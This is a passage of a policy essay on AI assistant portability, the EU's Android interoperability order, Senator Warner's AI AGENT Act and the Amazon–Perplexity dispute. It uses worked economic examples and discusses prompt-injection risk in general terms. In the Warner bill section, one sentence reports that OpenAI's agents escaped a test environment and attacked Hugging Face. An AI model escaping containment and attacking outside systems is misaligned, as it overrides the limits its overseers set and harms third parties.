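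In the Bloomberg Law article *AI Companies Are Charting a Path to Lock Users in for Life* (2025), Jonathan Skrmetti, the attorney general of Tennessee, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier fear that users will stay with an assistant out of inertia, regardless of its quality or privacy. They want American states to require free movement between models without prescribing the method, though they accept that a barrier may be justified if a transfer would expose data to untrustworthy companies. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) identifies a psychological obstacle to switching as well, because people also confide their coping routines and relationship troubles to assistants. It proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that memory held by leading firms raises switching costs and market concentration, and that portability weakens both effects.

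Google, Meta and Anthropic have built import tools without a mandate, and each gains when a rival's users can bring their history. No company gains in the same way from making its own exports complete, so a law is more likely to be needed for exports.

### A worked example

Suppose Marta pays $20 a month for her assistant, and a rival costs the same and is just as good except that it knows nothing about her. She values the memory her assistant has built up at $5 a month. If a new assistant could never learn what the old one knows, her provider could raise the price by $5, let the service decline by an amount she values at $5, or combine smaller changes that add up to $5, and she would stay.

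But a new assistant learns. Suppose it makes up 50 cents of the gap each month and catches up after ten months. Marta's loss starts at $5 a month and shrinks to nothing, averaging $2.50 over ten months, or $25 in all. If she plans a year ahead, she will accept a deal that is about $2.08 a month worse ($25 divided by 12) before she leaves. If she plans two years ahead, she will accept only $1.04, but if she thinks only of next month, she will accept nearly the full $5.

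Portability reduces the gap at the start:

| Share of memory's value she can take | Gap at first, per month | Months to catch up | Total loss | Worse deal she accepts, per month over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | 10 | $25.00 | $2.08 |
| Half | $2.50 | 5 | $6.25 | $0.52 |
| Four-fifths | $1.00 | 2 | $1.00 | $0.08 |

Moving half of the memory removes three-quarters of the loss from switching, because the gap between the new assistant and the old one is smaller and closes sooner. The actual reduction would probably be less, because an export carries stated facts best, and Marta could repeat those to a new assistant in a few sentences. The conclusions that took a year to form are harder to replace and less likely to transfer.

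The same arithmetic applies to safety. Suppose Marta's provider saves money by testing less against prompt injection, and the chance that a hidden instruction costs her $2,000 rises from 1 in 2,000 each month to 1 in 1,000. This adds $1 a month to her expected loss. If she cannot take her memory with her, she is better off staying, since $1 is less than $2.08, and the provider keeps what it saved. If she can take four-fifths of it, she is better off leaving.

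But she would have to know about the change. She would see a price rise on her bank statement, whereas at the higher risk she would wait 83 years on average for her first such loss. She also would not count harm to other people, such as friends who received fraudulent messages from her hijacked assistant. Easier switching therefore discourages price rises much more reliably than it discourages neglect of safety.

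### The switching waves of 2026

Many people left an assistant in 2026, and their reasons show what they notice. The QuitGPT campaign began in January. Geo News (2026) names two causes: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting President Trump, and the US immigration enforcement agency was screening job applicants with a tool that ran on OpenAI's technology. The headline figure in Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* is the organisers' own unverified count of people who pledged to cancel.

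A larger wave followed at the end of February, when Anthropic refused a deal with the Pentagon and OpenAI then agreed to supply ChatGPT for classified work in its place (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and by another 51% the next day, and on 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. Yet ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily US users than the week before, and its mobile audience was still 60 times Claude's.

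Some of the effect lasted. Huang reports that uninstalls peaked in the week of 9 March at about 200% above their average. Claude led in daily downloads only from 1 to 5 March, but the gap stayed much narrower than before. Just before the wave, a Pew Research Center survey found that 6% of American adults had ever used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. By May, according to Huang, Claude's US market share was nearly 14%, up from 4.4% a year earlier.

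The boycott came on top of a larger, slower decline in ChatGPT's market share. Alberto's figures show its share of the US app market falling from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, before the Pentagon deal. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) described the trend three weeks before the deal. Even the 2.5 million signatures that QuitGPT later claimed equal less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users.

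These waves weaken the claim that users are already trapped. Users left without any portability law, though Lee notes that Claude had recently added a tool for importing memory. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, 14 of 45 Claude users had switched from another assistant, compared with 12 of 139 ChatGPT users. But uninstalls rose sharply while daily use fell only slightly, so many of those who left were probably light users, who had the least memory to lose. Nobody has yet measured how much someone with three years of history loses by leaving.

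In these waves, people left over political donations, immigration enforcement and military contracts, all of which were in the news. They did not leave over a technical safety failure, such as an assistant becoming easier to hijack.

### Does competition make assistants safer?

In *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), the peacebuilding adviser Lena Slachmuijlder calls the freedom to leave "a safety feature". She cites new public rankings of AI models, including one on child safety, and a counter-terrorism test that three in five of more than 130 models failed. She argues that such results matter only if people can act on them. Moure and colleagues likewise list weaker safety guardrails among the things a company can get away with once its users are stuck.

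The freedom to leave is also useless to people who don't know they should leave. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* examines why people who say they care about privacy often do little to protect it. It finds that not knowing whether a provider trains its models on their conversations explains this better than indifference does. How well an assistant resists prompt injection is much harder to discover than a published training policy.

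Competition can also reduce quality that people do see. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, analyse a market in which one company supplies an AI model and two competing firms adapt it with their own data, as makers of legal assistants do. More data makes a better product but costs more to prepare and process. Demand for the first firm's product is

1 − p₁ + q₁ − θp(p₁ − p₂) + θq(q₁ − q₂),

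where p is price and q is quality. The number θp measures how strongly customers react to a difference in price between the firms, and θq how strongly they react to a difference in quality. In equilibrium, consumers gain when quality minus price goes up.

When price competition strengthens (a higher θp), both firms cut their prices. Each extra customer then brings in less profit, so the firms have less reason to spend on quality. The model's supplier partly offsets this by charging less for adaptation. Qian and colleagues show that the offset is too weak when data preparation and computing are cheap, because firms' spending on quality then responds strongly to falling margins. Quality drops by more than price, and consumers lose. Consumers gain when those costs are high, so a policy that helped them by strengthening price competition can begin to hurt them as computing becomes cheaper. Stronger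 competition on quality (a higher θq) always helps them.

The model covers firms that share one supplier, not rival assistants with their own AI models, and its "quality" is not safety. It also assumes that customers can see quality. It still helps clarify the dispute. Easier switching would probably raise both θp and θq, because customers who can switch easily react more to any difference they notice in price or quality. Neither parameter captures safety that nobody can observe, so a provider that spends money on it wins no customers by doing so. It may even lose some if its assistant asks for confirmation before every payment and a rival's does not.

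*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) reaches a related conclusion, that liability rules should make companies pay for harm from AI work they deploy unchecked, so that careless firms do not outcompete careful ones. People first adopted AI for work they could check in seconds, such as a picture or a short piece of code. Checking what an agent did over several hours costs far more, while the agent's work keeps getting cheaper. It then becomes rational for each company to deploy the work unchecked, because the company keeps the gain and others share the risk.

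Competition therefore seems likely to make assistants safer only where someone makes safety visible or makes its absence expensive for providers. Mandates could help by requiring comparable test results from every assistant that gains access, including Gemini. Providers would then compete on safety, which is otherwise hidden, and in the model of Qian and colleagues, such competition never harms consumers.

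### The risk of one dominant assistant

Supporters of openness make another safety argument that does not depend on what users know. If most people use the same assistant, any flaw in it reaches most people. EconoTimes reports about 61 billion ChatGPT sessions in September. At that scale, a fault that appeared in one session in a million would affect about 61,000 sessions a month.

Spreading users among providers makes it less likely that everyone is exposed at once, but does not by itself reduce the average harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 million people use one assistant, which has a 10% chance each year of a flaw that lets attackers hijack it. On average, 10 million people a year are exposed. If four providers have 25 million users each, and each has an independent 10% chance of such a flaw, the average is still 10 million. The chance that at least one provider has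 a flaw in a given year rises from 10% to 34%, but the chance that all 100 million people are exposed in the same year falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000.

That trade-off is worthwhile if very large failures are disproportionately bad, as they probably are. Banks could refund a million defrauded customers more easily than a hundred million at once, and people whose assistant had failed could use another while the provider fixed theirs. Attackers also have more to gain from a dominant assistant, which may raise the chance that someone finds its flaws. But small providers may be less careful. If each of the four had a 15% chance of a serious flaw, average exposure would rise to 15 million.

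The benefit also depends on the providers failing independently, which they may not. They are all vulnerable to prompt injection, and a fault in an interface that Google must open to everyone could affect every assistant that uses it. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI spreads "correlated blind spots", so rival products can pass each other's tests and share the same faults. Under the deal between Apple and Google, Gemini would power the default assistants on both iPhones and Android phones. Ten new assistants that all ran on Gemini would give Marta more choice, but a flaw in Gemini could still reach her through any of them.

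## The case for leaving access to the platform owner

Every new assistant also adds a developer Marta would have to trust with her phone, and Google thinks it should decide which assistants get deep access. Google does not propose to keep rivals off Android, where ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity already run as ordinary apps inside the sandbox. A phone maker can also give an assistant more access after vetting it. Perplexity has such a deal with Samsung, including its own wake phrase, according to *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability*, a submission by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. Under this arrangement, an assistant gets deep access by agreement, and a rival that nobody wants to deal with has no right to it.

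### Google's argument

Google made its fullest case on 5 August 2026, three weeks after the order, in the post by its Android security chiefs, Kleidermacher and Liderman. They write that consumers expect Google and the phone makers to keep the device safe, whereas third parties "simply do not have the same incentives". If a hijacked assistant emptied bank accounts, it would damage Android's reputation as well as that of the assistant's developer, who has little reason to care about the harm to Android.

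An honest developer's assistant can also endanger a phone, because it may fall to prompt injection, and certifiers have no settled test for that. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI systems only in December 2025, and Kleidermacher and Liderman consider them too general to deal with agents. They also argue that Google and the phone makers have threat intelligence and technical signals from the phones. A laboratory that examines an assistant once will not notice if it starts behaving badly a month later. Google therefore wants outside experts to advise while it keeps the power to approve, suspend and revoke access.

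The point about monitoring is the most convincing, and the order largely reflects it by letting Google suspend a certified assistant's access to the restricted features. The point about standards also counts against leaving access to Google. If nobody yet has a good test of whether an agent is safe, Google doesn't have one either, and a developer that Google rejected could not tell whether its assistant was dangerous or Google simply didn't want it.

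### Three objections to the order

Google's most serious objection is that rivals need no certificate to get ambient data, such as the live feed from the microphone and screen. Kleidermacher and Liderman warn of unvetted apps with "continuous, hidden background access to microphones and screens". Hidden access is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's published text, which gives rivals this feed "under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as apply to Google". Android would therefore have to tell users when a rival is listening if it has to tell them when Gemini is.

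The rest of the objection stands. A notice that an app is listening does not show Marta who made it. A spyware gang could publish a passable chatbot, get her consent and record the screen while she reads her bank statement. The gang could also keep the app running in the background without a certificate. The Commission replies that the GDPR and the EU's cybersecurity law continue to apply, but those laws deter a company with an office in Europe much more than a gang. Google's new power of suspension covers only the restricted features, so Google would have to stop such an app with its ordinary tools against malware.

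Google also objects to the user bypass that it says the order requires. One worry is scammers. Another, raised by Ashwini Rao, a company founder who signed the post, is consent fatigue, in which people who have to approve many steps of a long task stop reading the requests. But that would happen to Gemini's users as well.

The last objection is that independent certifiers would escape Google's oversight, but on Wolters Kluwer's reading of the order, Google approves the certifiers and can revoke any certificate. It loses the right to keep out an assistant that an approved certifier has passed. It can remove that assistant afterwards, but the developer can then appeal. The disagreement is therefore narrower than Google's wording suggests, though the delay before removal could matter if an assistant did damage in its first few days.

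### Apple's alternative

The order does not bind Apple, but Apple opposed it before Google's post appeared. Responding to the April draft, Apple (2026) called the measures "a large-scale security and privacy experiment on European users". It complained that the draft relied on consent screens alone, and that encryption cannot protect data from a program with privileged access to it. It also feared that Google could not keep its on-device models from companies that misuse them, for instance to make "nudification" apps. The July text addresses the complaint about consent for the five restricted features, but it requires no certificate for on-device models, which the Commission describes as already open to outside developers.

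Apple also proposed an alternative design, in which rivals would never have direct access to the user's apps. Marta's assistant would pass her request for groceries to a trusted agent inside the operating system. That agent would check the request against what she had asked for, carry it out and report back. Users could summon rival assistants in the same ways as the platform's own, and rivals would compete on the quality of their AI, expertise and user experience.

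This would reduce what a hijacked rival could do, and engineers could concentrate on hardening one agent. But that agent would still have to read untrusted text, so prompt injection could hijack it too. The arrangement would also limit competition, because a company that had found a better way to operate a supermarket's app could not use that method on an iPhone. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a technology blog post that is scathing about the order, notes that Apple has published no technical details and doubts that the Commission would accept the idea.

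### Free-riding and cost

ITIF's objections would apply even if every rival were safe. It argues that if Google must give competitors each new function free of charge, they can free-ride on its investment, and Google has less reason to build new functions. Google must also document the interfaces and provide technical help at its own expense. ITIF calls this de facto public utility regulation, which governments usually reserve for companies that supply services such as water or electricity. ITIF would require only the access that an equally efficient competitor needs to compete.

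How much the incentive weakens depends on where a feature's value comes from. Suppose a new feature costs Google €100 million. It would bring in €90 million from people who choose Gemini because no other assistant has the feature, and €50 million from people who buy an Android phone instead of an iPhone. Google would gain €40 million, so it would build the feature. If sharing the feature cut the Gemini revenue to €20 million, Google would lose €30 million and would not build it. But if the feature brought in €90 million from phone sales, Google would build it with or without sharing. Rivals' assistants might even increase phone sales by making Android phones more attractive. ITIF does not estimate either source of revenue.

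Article 6(7) requires access free of charge, so the Commission could not have let Google charge for it, although Google may charge for search data. After the final decision, ITIF (2026) argued that lawmakers should openly debate whether AI services get such access, rather than have the Commission settle the matter by interpretation. Lawmakers debated free access to operating systems in general, but they adopted the DMA before ChatGPT existed, so they are unlikely to have debated assistants that shop and send messages.

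Google's spending would be wasted if nobody used the new interfaces, which Daring Fireball considers the most likely outcome. Large providers may not think it worth building a special version for one operating system in one region. But at least one smaller developer is keen. The Commission consulted the Android developer of Home Assistant, an open-source home-automation project with a voice assistant, and the project's *A big win for Android interoperability* (2026) welcomes the result.

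### The Cyber Resilience Act

Critics also argue that one EU law requires what another forbids. The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as phones and software. Makers must "limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces", according to the text reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide. An attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to get in, so every interface Google opens to rivals adds to it. The CRA also requires products to process only the data they need for their intended purpose.

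*The DMA Compliance Trap*, by the economists Năsulea and Năsulea (2026), gives the fullest version of the argument. It calls the DMA and the CRA "structurally irreconcilable" when regulators apply them to the same system features. On its account, if Google opens the microphone and the screen to every qualifying service, it creates the weaknesses that the CRA requires it to avoid, and if it limits access to the minimum, it may breach the DMA. The paper cites the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty update from a legitimate security company with access to the core of computers' operating systems caused breakdowns around the world. Kleidermacher and Liderman quote the testing company DEKRA, which also sees a direct conflict.

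The wording of the CRA makes the conflict look less absolute. It requires makers only to limit attack surfaces, and a phone with no external interfaces would be useless. Which interfaces are necessary depends on a product's purpose, and if the DMA requires Android to support rival assistants, the access they need is arguably part of that purpose. Google would still have to build each interface as narrowly as it could. Kleidermacher and Liderman add that the CRA makes manufacturers check third-party components, but an assistant that Marta installs herself is probably not a component of her phone. CrowdStrike was an established and vetted supplier, so its failure suggests that vetting has limits, whoever does it.

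Năsulea and Năsulea also propose a way to resolve the conflict they call irreconcilable. All apps would get ordinary access, but only services with CRA certification would get deep access. Three months later the Commission adopted a broadly similar scheme, though Google writes the criteria. Even Jose Ruiz of Applus+ Laboratories, one of Google's signatories, says competition and cybersecurity can both be achieved. Still, neither Google nor a rival can be sure which law would prevail if the Commission demanded an interface that a cybersecurity authority considered unsafe.

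### The platform owner as judge

Google would be deciding on applications from companies that want Gemini's users. If its reviewers admit a dangerous assistant, Google faces angry customers and bad headlines. If they refuse a safe one, many people who would have used it will stay with Gemini, and hardly anyone will learn of the mistake. Even reviewers acting in good faith would therefore lean towards refusal.

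Independent certifiers are likely to have the opposite bias, toward approval, if developers pay their fees and can choose the most lenient. Google's power to revoke certificates limits that risk. The order provides less protection against Google's own bias, because Google appoints the body that hears appeals. Leaving access to private deals with phone makers, as Google prefers, would provide even less. A start-up would have to negotiate with one manufacturer after another, and none would have to explain a refusal. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, its first response to the order, describes the manufacturers' vetting as an existing safeguard but does not address that difficulty.

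Google presents its twelve signatories as independent experts. At least four work for companies that test or certify products: DEKRA, Applus+ Laboratories, SGS and TrustCB. These companies could earn money from certifying assistants, which gives them a reason to want strict vetting. It also gives them a reason to want independent certifiers, so they are not simply repeating Google's position. Google says the signatories support its call to consult security professionals, a much milder demand than its three objections. The most alarming quotation in the post, from David Rogers of the security company Copper Horse, concerns the April draft, which had no certificates.

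The post's statistics are weaker evidence. Kleidermacher and Liderman cite $442 billion lost to scams in one year, and a survey in which 44% of people reported encountering a mobile scam every day. They also put annual losses at about 1% of global GDP, though $442 billion is less than half of that. All these figures come from phones as they are now, when outside assistants rarely have deep access. They support the claim that fraudsters can trick people into giving consent, which counts against any easy bypass, but they do not show that third-party assistants cause more harm than Gemini. Showing that would require comparing how often attackers succeed against each assistant when the assistants have the same access.

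Colville (2026) disputes the platform owners' case in *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy*. Colville, an analyst at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, argues that users have been free to modify desktop computers for decades without a general collapse of security. He notes that Apple lets outside AI systems run on its Macs, that both Apple's and Google's app stores have admitted spyware, and that researchers have found security flaws in Gemini. He concedes that openness gives careless and malicious developers more opportunities, and wants independent experts to weigh the risk.

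Colville's desktop comparison supports his case less than he thinks. Daring Fireball observes that most people don't know what is running in the background on their computers, and that parts of the order require deeper access than macOS or Windows allow. Colville's argument about who should judge is stronger. The Commission has not always been careful in its replies either. *Consumers need not fear Google's DMA privacy claims, EU's Ribera says* (Hirst, 2026) reports that its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, told reporters that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about their privacy. No one can promise that about software that might be hijacked by anyone who can email the user.

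### Equal access by withdrawal

The DMA measures a rival's access against Google's own, so Google could in principle comply by taking functions away from Gemini. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini*, written a month before the final order, calls this the easiest route to equality. If Gemini became an ordinary app in Europe, Google would not have to build interfaces or issue certificates. Marta would lose the assistant that ordered her groceries and gain nothing in return.

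Walker, Google's president of global affairs, writes in *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act* that the company is removing live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants from Search in Europe to comply with another DMA decision. Google objects to the decision, and its statement does not show that removal was the only way to comply. Apple has held features back from the EU.

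It is unclear whether the Android order would permit a withdrawal. Daring Fireball has doubts, because the Commission wrote the measures on the assumption that Google would build the interfaces. Wolters Kluwer quotes the Commission's earlier Apple decision, which applied the duty to any feature "available to, or used by" the gatekeeper. On that reading, Google could not avoid the duty just by stopping Gemini from using screen automation. It would have to remove the function from Android in the EU, and phone makers and customers who relied on it would object. Removing it would also weaken Gemini against ChatGPT on Android phones, which about 60% of European mobile users carry.

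Delay is more likely, because Google would lose less from it. The order does not stop Google from launching a new function elsewhere first, and Google does not have to share the function with rivals until it launches in Europe. Marta could then wait months for something that Gemini already does for users in Brazil. The delay would also protect her from the function's flaws, which is a real benefit if the function is risky, but Google would be choosing the date for commercial reasons as well as for her safety.

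## The case for opening access only to vetted services

Google has good reason to want assistants checked before they can operate a bank's app, but it also gains whenever a rival fails the check. One response is to give access only to services that meet published conditions, and to have someone other than the platform owner decide which services qualify. Those services would have a right to access that the owner could not withhold for commercial reasons. Europe already opens bank accounts to outside firms on roughly these terms, with public authorities licensing the firms. Android's certificates follow this model only in part, because Google writes the conditions and approves the certifiers.

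### A registry for companies that receive data

If a user asks Google to send their YouTube history to a start-up that recommends films, the DMA requires Google to send it. But, as the Data Transfer Initiative points out, the law does not specify how to check the start-up's security first. Large platforms therefore run their own reviews, so a start-up that also wants data from Meta and Apple has to answer similar questions for each, with different requirements.

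The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) instead checks each company once, against a common standard, so that many platforms can rely on the result. *Announcing DTI's Data Trust Registry* (2025) says a company must prove its identity, operate in a suitable jurisdiction, store data securely, be open with users about what it does, and show that the user authorised the transfer. DTI had hoped its pilot would attract ten companies and one platform willing to use the results when granting access. By April 2026 it had the platform and far more than ten companies, according to *DTI's Data Trust Registry is now post-pilot* (2026). Since June, listed services have been able to display a badge.

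The registry is voluntary, so a platform can ignore it. It also vets how a company handles data, not how its assistant behaves, so a company could meet the whole standard while its assistant still obeyed an instruction hidden in an email. DTI is working to extend the scheme to transfers between AI services, where it fits well because the danger is that Marta's conversations reach a careless or dishonest company. It would do much less to show whether an assistant should be allowed to operate her bank's app.

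### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June 2026. It would let every user of a large online platform appoint one or more AI assistants to shop, post and change settings there, on the same terms as if the user did so personally. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers in any month of the past year. The draft covers shops, social media, personal finance and AI services, so it would probably apply to ChatGPT as well as Amazon.

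A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, before its assistant could use a platform's interface. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they comply (self-attestation). The FTC or a certifier it recognises would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. Access seems to require only registration, so an assistant could apparently work for months before anyone examined it.

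The draft's duties go beyond security. An assistant would have to protect the user's data, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and keep real-time records of its actions that the user could ask to see. It could not use that data for advertising or benefit itself at the user's expense, and no contract or consent screen could waive any of this. An assistant that ordered groceries from the shop paying it the highest commission, when the same goods cost less elsewhere, would probably break these duties. The Android order limits Google's conditions to privacy, security and integrity, which leaves no obvious room for such a duty of loyalty. Warner has pursued the idea for years. His ACCESS Act, first introduced in 2019, would have let users hand their accounts to "trusted custodial services" with a strong duty of care, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2025).

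Platforms would keep a good deal of power. They could set their own security and privacy standards, which the FTC would publish, and refuse assistants that did not meet them. A platform would have to report each refusal and its reasons. The provider could appeal to the FTC, but the FTC could overturn the refusal only if it was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform had submitted. This review would be less independent than supporters of vetted access promise, though more independent than on Android, where Google appoints the appeals body.

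Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, as S. 5051, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that he cited the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents had carried out that month after escaping a test environment. It adds that the bill gives assistants a separate way to access each platform but does not address assistants that work through the user's own browser. Perplexity's Comet is one such assistant.

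### The right to act through an assistant

Data portability would let Marta export her order history from a supermarket's website and give it to another service. She could also let an assistant log in to her supermarket account and repeat last week's order, which wouldn't require moving any data to a competing shop. A supermarket could offer perfect exports and still ban the assistant.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) call the missing right a delegation right. The user could withdraw the delegation at any time, the account would remain hers, and the software could do only what she was already entitled to do and had authorised. The right would not entitle anyone to scrape a site or get around its security.

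To work out who should control this kind of access, they build a model with a user, an assistant's provider and a platform. Each invests before they bargain over the gains. The user sets up her instructions, the provider adapts its assistant to the platform, and the platform spends on infrastructure and fraud prevention. If *u*, *a* and *p* are these investments, together they produce

V = B · u^α · a^β · p^γ,

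where B is a positive constant and the exponents are positive and add up to less than one. Because the terms multiply, each investment is worth more when the others are larger. The assistant also causes expected harm,

K = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁a),

where ρ₀ is the risk if the provider invests nothing and ρ₁ measures how well its investment reduces that risk.

The three then divide the net gain, N = V − K, according to the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which they could join. The platform receives

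(2N + UP + AP − 2UA) / 6.

Here UP is what the user and platform could achieve without the provider, AP is what the provider and platform could achieve without the user, and UA is what the user and provider could achieve without the platform's cooperation. UA is zero if the platform may refuse assistants and positive if the user has a right to use one.

Suppose that N is €12, and that UP and AP are €3 each. Suppose also that a protected right would make UA €6. These numbers are invented, but the shares follow from the formula:

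| Who decides | User's share | Provider's share | Platform's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform may refuse | €3.50 | €3.50 | €5.00 |
| User has the right | €4.50 | €4.50 | €3.00 |

A platform that can refuse access takes more of the gain after users and providers have done their work. They expect this, so they invest less. Giving users a right of access corrects part of that problem. But the provider still receives only a third of the benefit of reducing harm, so it would not spend €2 on a safeguard that prevented €3 of damage.

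Zhang and Xu therefore prefer a conditional rule. If an assistant met a verifiable standard, a platform could not refuse it merely for being automated, but the platform could refuse any assistant that did not meet the standard. In their simulations, this rule loses less value than giving either side full control, though the parameters are illustrative and not estimated from a real dispute. They also expect the balance to differ between services. A shopping assistant mostly saves its user time, whereas one inside a messaging app reads messages from people who did not choose it.

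### Would platforms invest less?

The platform's €2 loss in the example need not reduce investment, as ITIF fears it would, because the incentive to invest depends on what the next euro of investment earns. UA does not depend on *p*, so the user's right leaves that return unchanged at first. The return then rises because users and providers invest more and all three parties' investments reinforce one another. In the model, a platform would therefore invest at least as much after losing its veto.

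That result depends heavily on leaving *p* out of UA, which seems wrong for a shop. An assistant that buys from Amazon without Amazon's cooperation still relies on its warehouses and fraud checks, so every improvement to them makes the assistant more useful. Suppose an improvement raises N by €3, which earns the platform €1. If it also raises UA by €1.50, the platform earns only 50 cents. The model also treats the platform as already built and has no separate term for the advertising that a shopping assistant might skip. It shows only that a right to delegate need not reduce investment, which leaves open the possibility that it would.

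The model's treatment of safety is also too favorable to the user's right. The provider's investment, *a*, covers both making the assistant more capable and making it safer, as Zhang and Xu acknowledge, so in the model a provider that invests more always causes less harm. A real provider could spend the whole sum on speed. This flaw strengthens the case for certification, because the model leaves out one way that providers with guaranteed access could cause harm.

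### Amazon and Perplexity

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity has tested how far a user's permission goes without such a law. In August 2025 Amazon blocked Perplexity's Comet from customers' private accounts. Perplexity got past the block with a new version within 24 hours, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sued in November.

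Judge Maxine Chesney had a precedent when she granted Amazon's injunction in March 2026. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that a platform could revoke a company's access even though users had willingly given the company their passwords. The Ninth Circuit paused Chesney's order before it took effect.

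In August the appeals court vacated the order because, according to Cooley, the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, so Amazon's refusal to authorise Perplexity no longer mattered under the hacking law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion, in which the court warned that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant. The August ruling concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win, so the case continues.

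Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. A day earlier it had begun to block Muse, Meta's assistant, with a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". So far, the customer's permission is enough to protect the assistant's provider from a hacking claim, but if she is the one who accesses the site, she may also be the one in breach of contract.

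Vetting could settle some of Amazon's complaints about Muse. Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, whereas Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. An independent examiner could find out who is right about the credentials, and registration would make the assistant identify itself. Amazon also objects that assistants bypass its personalised shopping pages. Under Warner's draft, this commercial grievance would not justify refusing access, because a platform's standards must address a threat to the platform or to user data.

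### Who pays, and who is kept out

Warner's draft lets platforms charge for heavy use, in proportion to its cost and risk, but does not specify who pays for certification. Presumably providers would. The draft bars the FTC from recognising a certifier that any single provider or platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one. But a certifier funded equally by four large platforms would still qualify. According to *Building Trust for Data Portability Within the DMA Framework* (Fish, 2025), DTI's partners include Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta. These companies compete, but they share an interest in giving outsiders less access.

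A fixed cost also weighs more heavily on small providers. If a proper security assessment cost $50,000 a year, a provider with 10 million users would pay half a cent per user, and one with 10,000 users would pay $5. Checking a company once for many platforms helps small providers most, because a start-up that would otherwise face ten reviews would face only one. Self-attestation is cheaper, but users learn little more from it than from the provider's own advertising.

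Warner's draft would require even people who run an assistant only for themselves to register. That looks excessive for a hobbyist, and the Free Software Foundation Europe objected to the same kind of requirement on Android. But the hobbyist's software can be dangerous. DTI describes people giving their local files and the passwords to their online accounts to OpenClaw, an AI agent that users run themselves, and calls this "wildly insecure". They do it because the agent is useful. If vetted access is slow or expensive, more people will give their passwords to unvetted software, so beyond some point stricter conditions make users less safe.

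### Approving software that changes every week

The FTC has 180 days to evaluate a registration. An assistant updated weekly would go through about 25 versions in that time, so the evaluation might describe software that no longer exists. The tools an assistant connects to can also change after approval. Warner's draft requires recognised certifiers to reassess assistants periodically but does not set the interval.

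A one-time check makes more sense for the company than for its software. A provider's legal identity and data storage procedures change much more slowly than its model, so DTI can reasonably vouch for them in its registry. An assistant's resistance to prompt injection depends on the version. Certifiers could run a standard set of attacks against every major update and publish the results, but that would cost more than an annual audit, and attackers would soon look for weaknesses the tests had missed.

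A provider's ongoing duties would still apply after it updated its assistant. If the assistant sent $900 to a fraudster, its records might show which instruction it had followed, and the provider could lose its registration for a pattern of violations. Each affected user would count as a separate violation for fines, so a large provider could face large fines. But the records would come too late to stop the payment, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not allocate the loss among the customer, the seller, the platform and the provider.

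### Who can cut off an assistant

Warner's draft gives users an easy way to withdraw permission from a hijacked assistant, but a user may be asleep when the hijacking happens. The FTC can deregister a provider, but it would first have to write the procedures for doing so. Realistically, only the platform could act in time, and the draft lets it immediately refuse an assistant that fails its security standards. The provider then has 14 days to fix the fault, and the platform can keep the assistant out until the provider proves the fault is fixed.

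Registration would probably make blocking more effective than it was when Perplexity got past Amazon's block within a day. If every assistant had to identify itself, a shop could block one without guessing which visitors were software. Platforms could also use a shared register to warn each other. The draft tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to find or write standards for communicating revocations in real time.

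As on Android, a platform could misuse this power against a competitor. Warner's draft would require the platform to submit its reasons for publication, which would discourage the weakest excuses. But the draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal, and a small provider might run out of money while waiting.

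## Can an assistant's memory be moved safely?

A certificate can show that a new assistant is fit to operate Marta's phone, but the assistant will still know nothing about her. The largest providers already offer tools to import a person's history from a rival, so we can see how much moves without a law requiring it and what can go wrong during the transfer.

### What moves today

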